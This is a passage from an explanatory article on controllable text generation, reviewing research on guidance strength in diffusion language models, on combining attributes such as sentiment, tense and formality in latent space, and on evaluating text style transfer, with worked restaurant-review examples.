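| Hardest task | 6.4% | 6.4% | 100% |

Stopping early was "noninferior" on all 13 tasks, meaning the 95 percent confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 3 percentage points. For sentiment, stopping early was better, so late guidance was harmful. Text also became more fluent on 11 of the 12 tasks where any prompt had a safe stopping point. On sentiment, perplexity fell from 55 to 35.

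The claim about all 13 tasks is weaker than it sounds. In the hardest task, no prompt switched, so the two methods were identical. In the other tasks, prompts that never switched counted as having no loss, which pulled the average loss toward zero. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at prompts that did switch, five of the 12 remaining tasks missed the 3-point limit, though all 12 met a 5-point limit. When they applied the recorded horizons to new texts, overall success fell from 72 to 69 percent.

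The horizon often came early, so a requirement can be nearly settled before most of the words are filled in. In a shorter test with 48 tokens, 55 percent of the positions were still blank at the typical horizon for sentiment, 70 percent for required words and 78 percent for length.

A text's content can be settled without any particular word being fixed in place. In 100 texts, the researchers overwrote a required word halfway through generation and kept the model from changing that position again. The word reappeared elsewhere in 96 percent of the guided endings and 92 percent of the unguided ones.

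Horizons differed far more between prompts than between types of requirement, and the type of requirement explained only about 10 percent of the variation. Stopping guidance at each prompt's own horizon beat the best common stopping point by 9.5 percentage points for required words, 11.9 for length and 13.4 for sentiment. But measuring one horizon requires generating 336 extra endings. A predictor that uses the model's confidence and needs little compute chose stopping points that worked about as well, but it was no better than chance on types of task it hadn't been trained on.

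Letting the model revise failing texts helped. The researchers blanked out three words the model had already written and continued with guidance. Success rose from 37 to 55 percent for prompts where the text had been on course and then went wrong, and from 9 to 24 percent for prompts where it had never been on course. Which words they blanked out made little difference.

### When a small push helps

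Zhou and colleagues also derived a condition for when a single guided step helps. Let q be the chance that the unguided model will finish successfully from a possible next state of the text. Let δ be the model's logit for that state with the condition minus its logit without it, which is how much guidance favours the state. For a small extra strength w, one guided step changes the expected chance of success by about

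w · Cov(δ, q)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when δ and q tend to be high together. A small push helps only if it favours next states that are more likely to end in success. Without guidance, the expected change in the chance of success is zero, because the current chance is already the average over possible next states.

The three tokens that could follow "The chicken was" make this concrete. The chances of success, meaning a positive finished review, are invented.

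| Next token | Probability at g = 1 | δ | Chance of success, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 20% | −0.92 | 20% |
| served | 30% | 0 | 60% |
| tender | 50% | 0.92 | 80% |

The average chance of success is 62 percent and the covariance is 0.159. A push of w = 0.1 should raise the chance by 0.1 × 0.159, or about 1.6 percentage points, to 63.6 percent. If success meant only that the review mentions the waiter, and all three words made this equally likely, the covariance would be zero and the push would not change the chance of success.

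The covariance can also be written as

Cov(δ, q) = ρ · σ(δ) · σ(q)

where σ measures how much a quantity varies between next states and ρ is the correlation. A small push therefore fails if guidance treats all next states alike, if they all have the same chance of success, or if guidance favours the wrong ones. In the last case ρ can be negative, and the push does harm.

This condition explains only part of the experiment. It is exact only for a vanishingly small push, and w = 2 isn't small. On 82 percent of the sentiment prompts that depended on guidance, the researchers detected no individual step with the predicted benefit. For required words, applying guidance only at the steps they did detect recovered about 18 percent of its total gain. They don't establish how the rest of the gain arises.

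### Learning a schedule for the strength

A program can also vary the strength of guidance throughout generation, rather than switching it off at one point. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) kept LLaDA-8B-Instruct fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a small separate network to set the strength. At 30 points during generation, the network chose among 13 strengths, from g = 1 to g = 4. It received the share of blanks remaining, the model's confidence, the previous strength and a measure of progress on the task.

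The reward came only at the end, because half-finished passages say little about the final quality. For turning negative restaurant and business reviews positive, it was

R = 0.6 · sentiment + 0.3 · fluency + 0.1 · similarity to the original

After training, the researchers averaged the network's choices into one fixed curve per task, so the strength varies over time but doesn't adapt to the individual review. They compared these curves with the best constant strength and several hand-made schedules, using 500 test sentences per task and 60 generation steps.

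| Schedule | Made positive | Content similarity | Perplexity | Right length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 32.8% | 68.7% | 137 | 76.0% | 302 |
| Rising | 38.2% | 72.1% | 326 | 87.2% | 379 |
| Falling | 26.0% | 62.1% | 95 | 63.2% | 399 |
| Highest in the middle | 38.6% | 72.7% | 163 | 78.0% | 295 |
| Learned | 40.2% | 75.9% | 110 | 92.8% | 206 |

The right-hand columns show results for shortening a sentence to between 40 and 80 percent of its original length, where the learned curve was clearly better. On sentiment, it led the schedule that peaked in the middle by only 1.6 percentage points, too small a difference to distinguish reliably from chance with 500 sentences, although its perplexity was much lower.

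Turning positive reviews negative was much easier, and every schedule scored above 97 percent. For "the pepper steak is another good one", the constant and learned schedules produced the same sentence, in which the steak was "another bad one".

The learned guidance strength rose and then fell for length and required words, and mostly fell for sentiment. Zhou and Van de Cruys infer that the model should establish sentiment early and then concentrate on fluency. This is consistent with the switching experiment, where late guidance did harm, though the two studies share authors and a model family. But the hand-made falling schedule had the worst sentiment score in the table, so lowering the strength over time isn't enough, and the exact strengths must matter too.

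The comparison is also biased towards the learned schedules on fluency, because they were trained to lower GPT-2 perplexity, the same measure used in the evaluation. With 30 steps instead of 60, a rising schedule made slightly more reviews positive than the learned schedule did (41.8 against 40.1 percent), but its perplexity was about three times as high.

In the paper's tests, learned schedules improved the trade-off between control and fluency but did not remove it, although the paper says they resolve the conflict. When the researchers gave control more weight in the reward, control improved and fluency got worse.

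### Guiding away from a weaker prediction

Guidance can also improve text when no attribute is requested. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* does this for continuous diffusion language models. Its method steers the text away from a weaker prediction, as autoguidance does, but takes that prediction from the model's own early layers.

A small network, which the paper calls a probe, receives the hidden states of an early layer and predicts the finished text. It isn't a classifier for an attribute such as sentiment. If x_s is the full model's prediction and x_w the probe's, the guided prediction is

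x = x_s + (λ − 1) · (x_s − x_w)

As with g, λ = 1 means no guidance. A higher λ moves the text further from the probe's cruder prediction. Training the probe doesn't change the main model, and running it adds about 2 percent to the computation for generating text. Ordinary autoguidance needs 1.4 to 2 times as much computation as the probe method because it runs a second model.

The researchers generated 1,000 texts per setting and compared perplexity at an entropy of 5.40, about that of the web text the models had trained on. Guidance lowered perplexity from about 38 to 23 for the 652-million-parameter ELF-L and from 79 to 65 for the smaller FLM-B. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a revised way of scoring answers, guidance also raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 1.4 points on SIQA, which asks about social situations.

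Probes on early layers worked best because later layers already contain much of the model's final prediction, so the difference x_s − x_w nearly vanishes. Ordinary autoguidance worked only if the weaker model came from the early stage of training when it still repeated phrases. The researchers suggest that guidance helps by pulling the text away from such repetition. Stronger guidance still reduced diversity, and they note that nobody fully understands why guidance works.

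### What the strength setting tells a user

For a single token, raising the guidance strength g by 1 multiplies the odds of one word against another by some factor. In the example with "The chicken was", this factor is 6.25 for "tender" against "dry", so the odds rise from 2.5 to 1 at g = 1 to about 16 to 1 at g = 2. The factor comes from the model's two predictions at that point, so it changes with the prompt and with every word already written. A strength of 2 therefore won't necessarily make a review twice as positive as a strength of 1.

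The scale also has no natural zero for the attribute. At g = 1, the model already follows the prompt, and 59 percent of LLaDA's texts in the sentiment task were positive, compared with 58 percent at g = 5. These percentages count the texts that passed a classifier's threshold and don't measure how favourable each one was, so they can't show whether a higher strength makes mildly positive texts more enthusiastic. In probe guidance, there is no attribute for λ to measure.

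The guidance strength is better understood as how hard the program pushes the model toward the condition. A user who wants a mildly favourable review may do better to ask for one in the prompt, then try a few low strengths on several similar prompts to see which works best.

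## Can several attributes be combined in one text?

A user may want a review that is positive, formal and in the past tense. Two sentiments, three tenses and two levels of formality make 12 combinations, and few datasets have labels for all three. Most methods therefore train a separate control for each attribute and combine the controls during generation. Developers can combine steering vectors or built-in concepts this way too, but the mathematics is simplest for classifiers.

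### Adding the classifiers' scores

If two attributes a and b are independent given the latent vector z, then p(a, b | z) = p(a | z) · p(b | z). Bayes' rule turns this into a sum:

log p(z | a, b) = log p(z) + log p(a | z) + log p(b | z) + constant

The gradients add up in the same way, so a program can follow both classifiers at once. The independence assumption only requires that, once the latent vector z is known, the sentiment gives no further information about the formality. It can therefore hold even though positive reviews may be more casual than negative ones across a whole collection.

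Even when the assumption holds, raising one classifier's score can lower another's. Let z₁ be how favourable a review is and z₂ how formal it is. The sentiment classifier is a logistic regression with weights (2, 0). The formality classifier has weights (−1, 2) because the formal texts in its training data were mostly complaints. The table shows the effect of steps of size 1 along the classifiers' gradients, starting from an average review and leaving out the prior p(z) for simplicity.

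| | Latent vector | Positive | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| One step toward positive | (1, 0) | 88% | 27% |
| Then one step toward formal | (0.27, 1.46) | 63% | 93% |
| Two steps along the summed gradients instead | (0.86, 1.36) | 85% | 87% |

The step toward positive sentiment lowers the formality classifier's score, and the step toward formality then undoes most of the gain in sentiment. This is predictable from the weights. When their dot product is negative, moving along one classifier's direction lowers the other's score, and here it is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −2. Summing the gradients gives a better compromise because each step takes account of both classifiers, but the formality classifier still gives higher scores to less favourable reviews.

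### Several small classifiers on one sentence vector

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, applied the sum to a sentence autoencoder. Their method, LatentOps, works as follows:

1. A small BERT model encodes a sentence as 64 numbers, and GPT-2 decodes them. Training changes only GPT-2's embedding layer, one extra transformer layer and the small networks that connect GPT-2 to the latent vector.
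2. The autoencoder then stays fixed. For each attribute, a small classifier learns to read the label from the latent vector, using 200 labelled examples per class.
3. Each classifier supplies an energy, E_i = −log p(a_i | z), which is low when the vector has the wanted attribute. The program adds them up with adjustable weights: E = Σ λ_i E_i.
4. To edit a sentence, the program starts from its latent vector. To write a new one, it draws a starting vector from a small network trained to imitate the vectors of real sentences.
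5. A differential equation moves the vector toward lower energy, and GPT-2 decodes the result.

Labels for different attributes can come from different sources. The reviews had no formality labels, so Liu and colleagues trained the formality classifier on another dataset, and a program labelled the tenses.

The differential equation in step 5 comes from diffusion models. It says how the vector changes at each instant as time t runs backward from noise to data:

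dz = −½ β(t) [z + ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(a | z)] dt

where β(t) sets the speed. The prior's gradient is again −z, so it cancels the first term and leaves

dz = ½ β(t) Σ λ_i ∇E_i dt

Because time runs backward, dt is negative and the vector moves toward lower energy. Nothing pulls it back toward the average sentence, so the starting point and the length of the move must keep it in a region where vectors decode well.

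The derivation also uses the same classifier at every noise level, which can't be exactly right because a classifier trained on clean vectors can be overconfident about noisy ones. It is safer to treat the equation as a controlled move downhill than as an exact way to draw sentences with the requested attributes.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on short reviews, with 150 sentences for each setting. The table shows the results when all three attributes had to be right. Self-BLEU measures how much the generated sentences overlap with one another, so a lower figure means more variety. The fine-tuned GPT-2 was trained with labels for the full combination.

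| | Sentiment | Tense | Formality | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentOps | 97% | 92% | 93% | 25.8 | 21.1 |
| FUDGE | 67% | 64% | 62% | 11.5 | 35.9 |
| PPLM | 82% | 57% | 56% | 17.5 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97% | 92% | 87% | 10.3 | 36.8 |

These success rates are for each attribute separately, but they limit how many sentences could have had all three. LatentOps failed on 3, 8 and 7 percent, so at least about 82 percent of its sentences had all three attributes, even if no sentence failed on more than one. The share was at most 62 percent for FUDGE and 56 percent for PPLM. Adding attributes reduced LatentOps's accuracy only a little, since its sentiment accuracy was 99 percent when sentiment was the only attribute requested.

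LatentOps had the highest perplexity. Its sentences were less predictable than real reviews, which scored 15.9, but more varied than those of the other methods. The small number of labels may also have favoured LatentOps, because learning to judge unfinished sentences from 200 examples, as FUDGE must, is harder than learning to read a label from a vector of 64 numbers.

The compact vector makes the method fast. It wrote 150 sentences in 5.5 seconds, compared with 36.1 seconds for FUDGE and 3,182 for PPLM. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the differential equation with Langevin dynamics, a common sampling method that follows the gradient and adds random noise. Perplexity fell to 2.3, but only because the program kept writing near-copies of sentences such as "awesome food is great as always!"

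### One edit after another

The sequential edits are most similar to the example with two classifiers. Liu and colleagues took formal, positive sentences and made them informal, then negative, then changed them to the present tense. For each edit, the table shows how many sentences had each attribute afterward, according to separate classifiers, and how much their words overlapped with the original (BLEU).

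| After the edit to | Informal | Negative | Present tense | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 85% | 7% | 7% | 64.2 |
| Negative | 75% | 92% | 7% | 42.1 |
| Present tense | 61% | 83% | 74% | 20.7 |

Each new edit partly undid the earlier ones. By the end, more than a quarter of the informal sentences had become formal again, and some of the negative ones were no longer negative. The first edit, however, left sentiment and tense almost unchanged. Interference therefore depends on which attributes are combined and in what order, and testing a single attribute wouldn't reveal it.

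FUDGE shows a different kind of interference. Its edit for informality worked on only 4 percent of sentences, but the share rose to 49 percent after the edit for negative sentiment. Making the text more negative evidently also made it more casual.

In one example, "the flowers and prices were great" became "and the flowers and prices are terrible!" The sentiment, tense and formality all changed as intended, and the sentence is still about flowers and prices. However, the informality consists only of an extra "and" and an exclamation mark, which is less than a person would mean by an informal tone.

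Setting two attributes at once worked better than setting them in sequence. When set together, sentiment and tense each had a 95 percent success rate, compared with 83 and 74 percent at the end of the sequence. The comparison is loose because the sequence also included formality. In the worked example, summing the gradients also did better than alternating between them.

Editing succeeded partly because the program chose among candidates. For each edit, it decoded 20 slightly different vectors and kept the sentence that best matched both the desired attribute and the original sentence. In a sentiment test, accuracy rose from 75 percent with two candidates to 95 percent with 20. Liu and colleagues studied only single sentences and warn that longer texts may behave differently.

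### When the labels come from different kinds of text

LatentOps generated text in one domain. Combining attributes is harder when each set of labels comes from a different domain, because the training data may contain no text with the requested combination. In *MacLaSa*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2023) took sentiment labels from film reviews and topic labels from news articles, then tried to generate text for all eight combinations of two sentiments and four topics, such as a negative text about sport.

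An autoencoder may place film reviews in one region of the latent space and news in another. A vector that satisfies both classifiers could then lie in the gap between them, where the decoder has had little practice. Ding and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the two regions together:

L_D = ‖ average z of the film reviews − average z of the news articles ‖

A second term keeps the attributes within each group distinguishable. Without it, the encoder could make the averages equal by discarding the information about the attributes. After training, the program adds the classifiers' energies and solves the same differential equation as LatentOps.

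| | Both attributes right | Perplexity | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 18.1% | 25.6 | 40.56 |
| LatentOps | 44.4% | 26.1 | 0.10 |
| Contrastive Prefixes | 53.0% | 52.6 | 0.59 |
| MacLaSa | 59.2% | 28.2 | 0.10 |
| MacLaSa without L_D | 51.2% | 28.5 | 0.10 |

Contrastive Prefixes, the strongest competitor, trains a short list of artificial tokens for each attribute and joins the lists. Ding and colleagues report that their method improves on it by 11.62 percent in relative terms, or 6.2 percentage points. Four annotators rated the new method's text 3.54 out of 5 for having the right attributes, compared with 2.67 for the next best method, though their agreement with one another was only fair.

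Two texts in five still lacked at least one of the two attributes, and LatentOps did far worse here than on restaurant reviews. Texts generated from random vectors, without steering, had both attributes right 13 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance with eight combinations.

Some combinations are also easier than others. In a plot of the latent space, negative texts lay closer to world news than to sport, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the wars, diseases and famines in world news. A method can therefore have a good average score but do poorly on rare combinations, where users need it most.

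The starting point affected the results, as expected given the cancelled prior. When the program drew starting vectors from the plain bell curve instead of from the network that imitates real sentences, the success rate fell from 58 to 38 percent and perplexity rose from 27 to 37.

Pulling the regions together takes more data and more training. Ding and colleagues used 20,000 sentences per attribute and have to retrain the whole autoencoder whenever they add an attribute. LatentOps needs only a new small classifier for each new attribute, trained on 200 examples per class.

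### Straightening out irregular regions

Equal averages don't guarantee that two regions overlap. A ring and a disc in the middle of its hole have the same centre but share no points. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) argues that the regions for real attributes are often lopsided and sometimes not convex, so a straight line between two points in a region can pass outside it. If the vectors of positive reviews form a crescent, the average of two of them may fall in the hollow and decode to text that isn't positive. Following a classifier's gradient can also fail, because the search can get stuck at a point that is only locally the best.

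The method in this paper, PriorControl, trains an invertible function F that maps each latent vector z to a new vector u = F(z), such that every attribute's region becomes a simple Gaussian cloud. The densities in the two spaces are related by

p(z | a) = π(u | a) · |det(∂F/∂z)|

where π is the Gaussian density and the last factor measures how much F stretches the space around z. To combine attributes, the program takes a weighted average of the centres of their clouds, adds some random variation and applies F backwards. A language model then writes from the resulting latent vector.

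The stretching factor is the same for every attribute at a given point, so if the positive cloud is denser than the negative one at u, the positive region is also denser at the matching z. The user can therefore adjust sentiment by moving u along the line from the negative centre to the positive one, which should shift the balance toward positive at a known point on the line. In the paper's experiments, measured sentiment rises steadily, at least in coarse steps.

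Another of the paper's guarantees is weaker than it sounds. The paper defines a vector as having an attribute if the attribute's density there is above zero, but a Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so every vector has every attribute under this definition. Straightening the regions also doesn't create examples of a missing combination, so the decoder may still have to generate text from a vector unlike those it was trained on.

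With one attribute requested at a time, PriorControl got 97.1 percent of sentiments and 95.9 percent of topics right, compared with 91.1 and 69.4 percent for LatentOps. The large gap on topics fits the argument about irregular regions. The paper also reports better results than earlier methods for several attributes at once.

### AND in a diffusion model

All these methods depend on compressing a text into one vector. Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, combine conditions without classifiers in diffusion models that work directly with tokens. They define three operations: AND requires a text to satisfy two conditions, OR requires it to satisfy either, and NOT excludes texts that satisfy a condition.

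For AND, the natural choice is to multiply the probabilities under the two conditions. In a diffusion model, this can mean either multiplying the probabilities of finished texts and then working out the probabilities of their noisy versions, or adding noise under each condition first and then multiplying the probabilities of the noisy passages.

A one-word text shows that the order matters. The word is either "tender" or "dry", and each of two conditions makes "tender" 80 percent likely. Half the time, noise replaces the word with a random choice between the two words.

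- Multiplying first gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for "tender" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "dry", or 94 percent "tender". Noise then reduces this to 72 percent.
- Adding noise first gives 65 percent "tender" under each condition. Multiplying then gives 0.4225 against 0.1225, or 78 percent.

Adding noise averages over possibilities, and the result of combining averaging with multiplying depends on which comes first. OR and NOT only add and subtract probabilities, so the order doesn't matter for them.

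Koulischer and colleagues point out that this separates two kinds of classifier-free guidance that researchers had treated as equivalent. Guidance for discrete tokens adds logits, which corresponds to mixing the finished texts, while guidance for continuous vectors adds gradients, which corresponds to mixing the noisy ones. Continuous guidance doesn't lead exactly to the sharpened distribution of finished samples that its formula suggests. Discrete guidance does in theory, if the model predicts whole texts, but practical models predict each position separately, which makes it an approximation too.

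For mixing noisy passages in a discrete model, the paper derives a rule that adds up the rates at which each condition would change a token. The derivation combines one condition's probability before a token changes with the other conditions' probabilities after it changes, as though they were the same, so the rule is also better treated as an approximation.

Multiplying conditional predictions also isn't the same as adding classifiers. If the attributes are independent given the text x, Bayes' rule gives

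p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) · p(x | b) / p(x)

and the plain product leaves out the division by p(x). A word that is ten times as common as another under every condition would become a hundred times as common in the product, although neither condition favours it. Koulischer and colleagues tested AND only on artificial sequences of two kinds of token, where the samples approached the exact target. Whether it could make a review both positive and formal remains untested.

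### A running estimate of the attribute

OR and NOT need to know how likely the unfinished text is to end up with the attribute. Koulischer and colleagues obtain this from the two predictions that classifier-free guidance already makes. Each time the passage changes from x_{t−1} to x_t, the program updates its estimate:

log p(a | steps 0 to t) = log p(a | steps 0 to t−1) + log p(x_t | x_{t−1}, a) − log p(x_t | x_{t−1})

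In the earlier example, "tender" raised the chance of a positive review from 30 to 75 percent. If the next word is 1.2 times as likely in a positive review as in general, the estimate rises to 90 percent. If the word is equally likely in both, the estimate stays at 75 percent.

In masked diffusion, the current passage contains every word revealed so far, so an estimate based on the history is also right for the passage. With uniform noise, where words can change again, the estimate is right for the passage only if the sampler exactly reverses the noising process. On artificial data, where the correct probability is known, the estimate matched it for both kinds of noise.

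With trained models, the estimate fluctuated and was overconfident. Koulischer and colleagues therefore multiply each update by a number τ below 1 and can add a small constant δ. The constant counteracts a downward drift, which occurs because the program usually picks words that the unconditional prediction favours, so the difference between the two predictions tends to be negative.

To calculate OR, the program averages the predictions under the different conditions, weighting each by its current probability. Koulischer and colleagues note that ordinary generation doesn't need this averaging, because the program could pick one condition at random beforehand and keep to it.

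NOT is more useful. Removing the texts with attribute a from all texts leaves

p(x | not a) = (p(x) − p(a) · p(x | a)) / (1 − p(a))

and the matching prediction for a blank is

p_not = p_uncond − w · (p_cond − p_uncond), where w = p(a | x_t) / (1 − p(a | x_t))

This resembles guidance with a negative strength, but the strength w depends on how likely the text is to have the unwanted attribute. When that probability is 0.1, w is only 0.11, so the guidance barely changes the text. At 0.5, w is 1, and at 0.9 it is 9.

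For the word after "The chicken was", the unconditional prediction in the earlier example was 50 percent "dry", 30 percent "served" and 20 percent "tender". The prediction for a positive review was 20, 30 and 50 percent for the same words. If the probability of a positive review is 0.3, the value of w for avoiding one is 0.43, and the new prediction is 62.9 percent "dry", 30 percent "served" and 7.1 percent "tender".

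The formula is sensitive to errors in the estimate. If the program wrongly estimated the probability at 0.5, "tender" would get −10 percent. Adding logits always gives valid probabilities, because the sum is passed through a softmax.

### Which words move the estimate

Because tokens change one at a time or in small groups, a person can see which words changed the estimate. Koulischer and colleagues had LLaDA-8B-Instruct write encyclopedia-style sentences about a topic, such as dairy products. They tracked a narrower class, such as cheese, by comparing the model's predictions under a prompt to include that class with its predictions under a prompt to avoid it. The table gives some of the largest changes in log probability over 1,000 samples.

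| Topic | Class | Words that raised the estimate | Words that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy product | Cheese | cheddar +2.4, Swiss +1.4 | yogurt −6.8, cream −0.5 |
| Beverage | Wine | wine +2.3, cabernet +1.3 | syrup −5.5, ginger −3.9 |
| Sweet | Candy | candy +2.8, lollipop +0.8, are +0.5 | marzipan −2.1, cookies −0.7 |
| Domestic animal | Dog | dog +4.0 | cat −3.4 |

Without further scaling, +2.4 means that "cheddar" was about 11 times as likely under the prompt asking for cheese as under the other. Most of the words make sense, including "Swiss", which isn't the name of a cheese but often comes before one. A few are odd. "Marzipan" lowered the estimate for candy, and "are" raised it, perhaps because sentences about candy tend to be in the plural.

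The estimate was also accurate. In 94 percent of comparisons, it was higher for a sentence that contained the class than for one that didn't. When Koulischer and colleagues compared two or three classes, such as wine, brandy and tequila, the class with the highest final estimate matched the finished sentence in 95 to 99 percent of cases. The 95.6 percent result for cats and dogs is less impressive than it looks because 84 percent of those sentences were about dogs.

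These classes are concrete and have distinctive vocabulary. The paper doesn't test whether the readings would be as clear for formality and tone, which depend on many small choices throughout a text.

### Where NOT helps

The best results for NOT come from antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. Their sequences fall into seven gene families, which range from 0.5 to 44 percent of the training sequences. The task was to generate natural-looking sequences while leaving out one family.

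Koulischer and colleagues compared negative guidance at a fixed strength with NOT. They tuned the fixed strength once for common families and once for rare ones. The first figure in each cell is the share of sequences that still belonged to the unwanted family. The second is a distance from real sequences of the other families, where lower is better.

| | Removing a common family | Removing a rare family |
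|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 27.8% / 0.174 | 3.2% / 0.007 |
| Fixed strength, tuned for common families | 1.3% / 0.104 | 0.2% / 0.326 |
| Fixed strength, tuned for rare families | 18.6% / 0.084 | 1.7% / 0.020 |
| NOT, same settings for both | 1.0% / 0.074 | 1.6% / 0.010 |

A fixed strength that removes a common family damages the sequences when the unwanted family is rare, and one suited to rare families leaves many sequences from common families in place. NOT avoids this problem because its strength starts in proportion to p/(1 − p), where p is the unwanted family's frequency. The ratio is 0.79 for the largest family and 0.005 for the smallest. Some of NOT's advantage may come just from using each family's frequency. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a fixed strength scaled by the same ratio, which would have been fairer.

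In text, NOT had no such advantage. LLaDA had to write about a topic while avoiding one class, for example about beverages but not wine.

| | Correct | Contained the class | Off topic or badly formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Prompt asking it to avoid the class | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| Negative guidance, fixed strength | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| NOT | 79% | 8% | 14% |

The three restricted methods differ in correct answers by no more than the margin of error. Koulischer and colleagues recommend fixed negative guidance for text because it has one setting to tune, while NOT has three. They regard the text experiment mainly as a check that NOT can match a prompt, since antibody and image models have no prompt where a user could say what to avoid.

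The method also reacts late, because the estimate changes only after a word has appeared. If a review must not mention chicken, the push may still be weak when the model writes "chicken", and plain masked diffusion can't replace the word later. Koulischer and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of each possible word before choosing one, much as FUDGE scores candidate tokens, but they leave this for future research.

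## How well can an existing text be rewritten in a new style?

A rewrite of our review, unlike a new review, has to keep the roast chicken, the lemon tart and the waiter. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Text Style Transfer* that preserving content is harder with text than with pictures. Changing a random word in a sentence will probably alter its meaning, whereas changing one pixel hardly affects how a picture looks.

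### Does sentiment count as style?

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, reject sentiment as a test of style transfer because changing a text's sentiment changes its meaning. For example, a review that calls the chicken tender instead of dry makes a different claim about the food. They define style as patterns of word choice and grammar among sentences with roughly the same meaning, so a good rewrite has to be a paraphrase of the original. They tested formality and Shakespeare's style instead, because both can change while the message stays the same.

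The objection limits what sentiment tests can show, because a system may be good at replacing opinion words but unable to make a letter more formal without changing its message. But the line between style and meaning isn't sharp, and Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some linguists consider the two inseparable. *Text Style Transfer* illustrates formality with "let's hang out on Sunday afternoon!" and "We will arrange a meeting on Sunday afternoon," though hanging out and holding a meeting are not quite the same plan.

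Existing systems also did badly at changing a text's formality. Human annotators judged fewer than 25 percent of the rewrites from two leading systems to be paraphrases of the original. One of the two was the back-translation system of Subramanian and colleagues.

Krishna and colleagues' method, STRAP, first paraphrases a sentence to try to remove its style. A GPT-2 model trained for the target style then rewrites the paraphrase. Each style's model is trained to reconstruct original sentences from their paraphrases, so the method doesn't need matching pairs of sentences in two styles. A classifier for 11 styles, including tweets and the Bible, correctly identified the style of 88.9 percent of the original sentences and 42.5 percent of the paraphrases. After retraining on paraphrases, it identified the style of 65.8 percent of them, so paraphrasing hides much of the style but doesn't fully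 remove it.

### Why the scores must be joint

Suppose 90 percent of a system's rewrites have the right style, 80 percent preserve the content and 85 percent are fluent. If each failure falls on a different sentence, 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 percent of the rewrites fail and 55 percent are good on all three measures. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 80 percent are good. The three averages don't determine where in this range the system falls.

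Krishna and colleagues exposed the problem with a deliberately useless system. For formality, it copied the input 40 percent of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. To catch such systems, they multiplied the three scores for each sentence x before averaging over the N test sentences:

J = (1/N) Σ style(x) · similarity(x) · fluency(x)

Style and fluency are each scored 0 or 1, so a sentence that fails either one gets an overall score of 0. The table shows the results for formality, with every score on a scale of 0 to 100.

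| | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of the averages | Joint score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Back-translation | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

The useless system matches back-translation on the averages, but its joint score is far lower because its copies have the wrong style and its random sentences have the wrong content. Only three of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed combined the measures sentence by sentence.

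STRAP also makes mistakes that only a content check would catch. For example, it rewrote "Have you importuned him by any means?" in biblical style as "hast thou ever tried to import him?"

### Moving a sentence inside a frozen model

The sentence autoencoders in earlier sections need training before they can turn a sentence into a latent vector. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found such vectors for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters without changing the model. For each sentence x, they looked for a vector z that makes GPT-2 write x when the program adds z to its hidden states. They started from random numbers and used gradient descent to find

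ẑ = argmax_z Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, z)

which is the vector that gives the tokens of x the highest total log probability. Added at layer 6 or 7 of the model's 12 layers, a vector of 768 numbers reproduced sentences almost perfectly, even if the program added it only at the first token. Adding it to the input embeddings or just before the output worked badly.

To make a negative sentence positive, Subramani and colleagues moved its vector along the difference between two averages:

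z_new = z_source + λ · (average z of positive sentences − average z of negative sentences)

Each average came from 100 labelled reviews, and λ sets the strength. The table shows one edit in each direction.

| λ | Toward positive | Toward negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the desserts were very bland. | the taste is excellent! |
| 0.5 and 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | the desserts were very tasty. | the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter |
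| 2 | the desserts were very tasty. | the taste is unpleasant. |

The edit of the desserts is what we want for our restaurant review, but the sentence stays the same until λ reaches a certain strength and then changes abruptly, because each sentence has a region of vectors that all decode to it. Other edits lost the content, such as one that turned "it was delicious!" into "it was a very bad night."

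Overall, the method did about as well as the autoencoder of Shen and colleagues, which needed far more labelled data. Systems based on unsupervised translation did much better, but on a different test set. The successful examples also make the latent space look more orderly than it is. When Subramani and colleagues drew 24 random vectors with the same averages and variances as real ones, only five produced full sentences.

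### Guiding a paraphrase with a style model

In the vector method, nothing protects the dishes during the move. Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *ParaGuide*, keep a paraphrase of the source available throughout the rewriting:

1. A paraphrasing model restates the source text, which removes part of its style.
2. A diffusion model starts from random noise and reconstructs the text, using the paraphrase as a guide to the content.
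3. At each step, the program shifts the model's logits toward the target style. For formality or sentiment, it follows the gradient of a classifier. For an author's manner, it reduces the average distance between the text and samples of the author's writing, measured with style embeddings.
4. The program draws words from the shifted logits, adds a little less noise than before and repeats the process.

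A style embedding is a vector from a network trained to place texts by the same author close together. Steering with it requires a few samples of the target author's writing but no name for the style. The guidance is strongest in the middle of generation because early predictions are too incoherent for the style model to score, and large changes near the end make the text ungrammatical.

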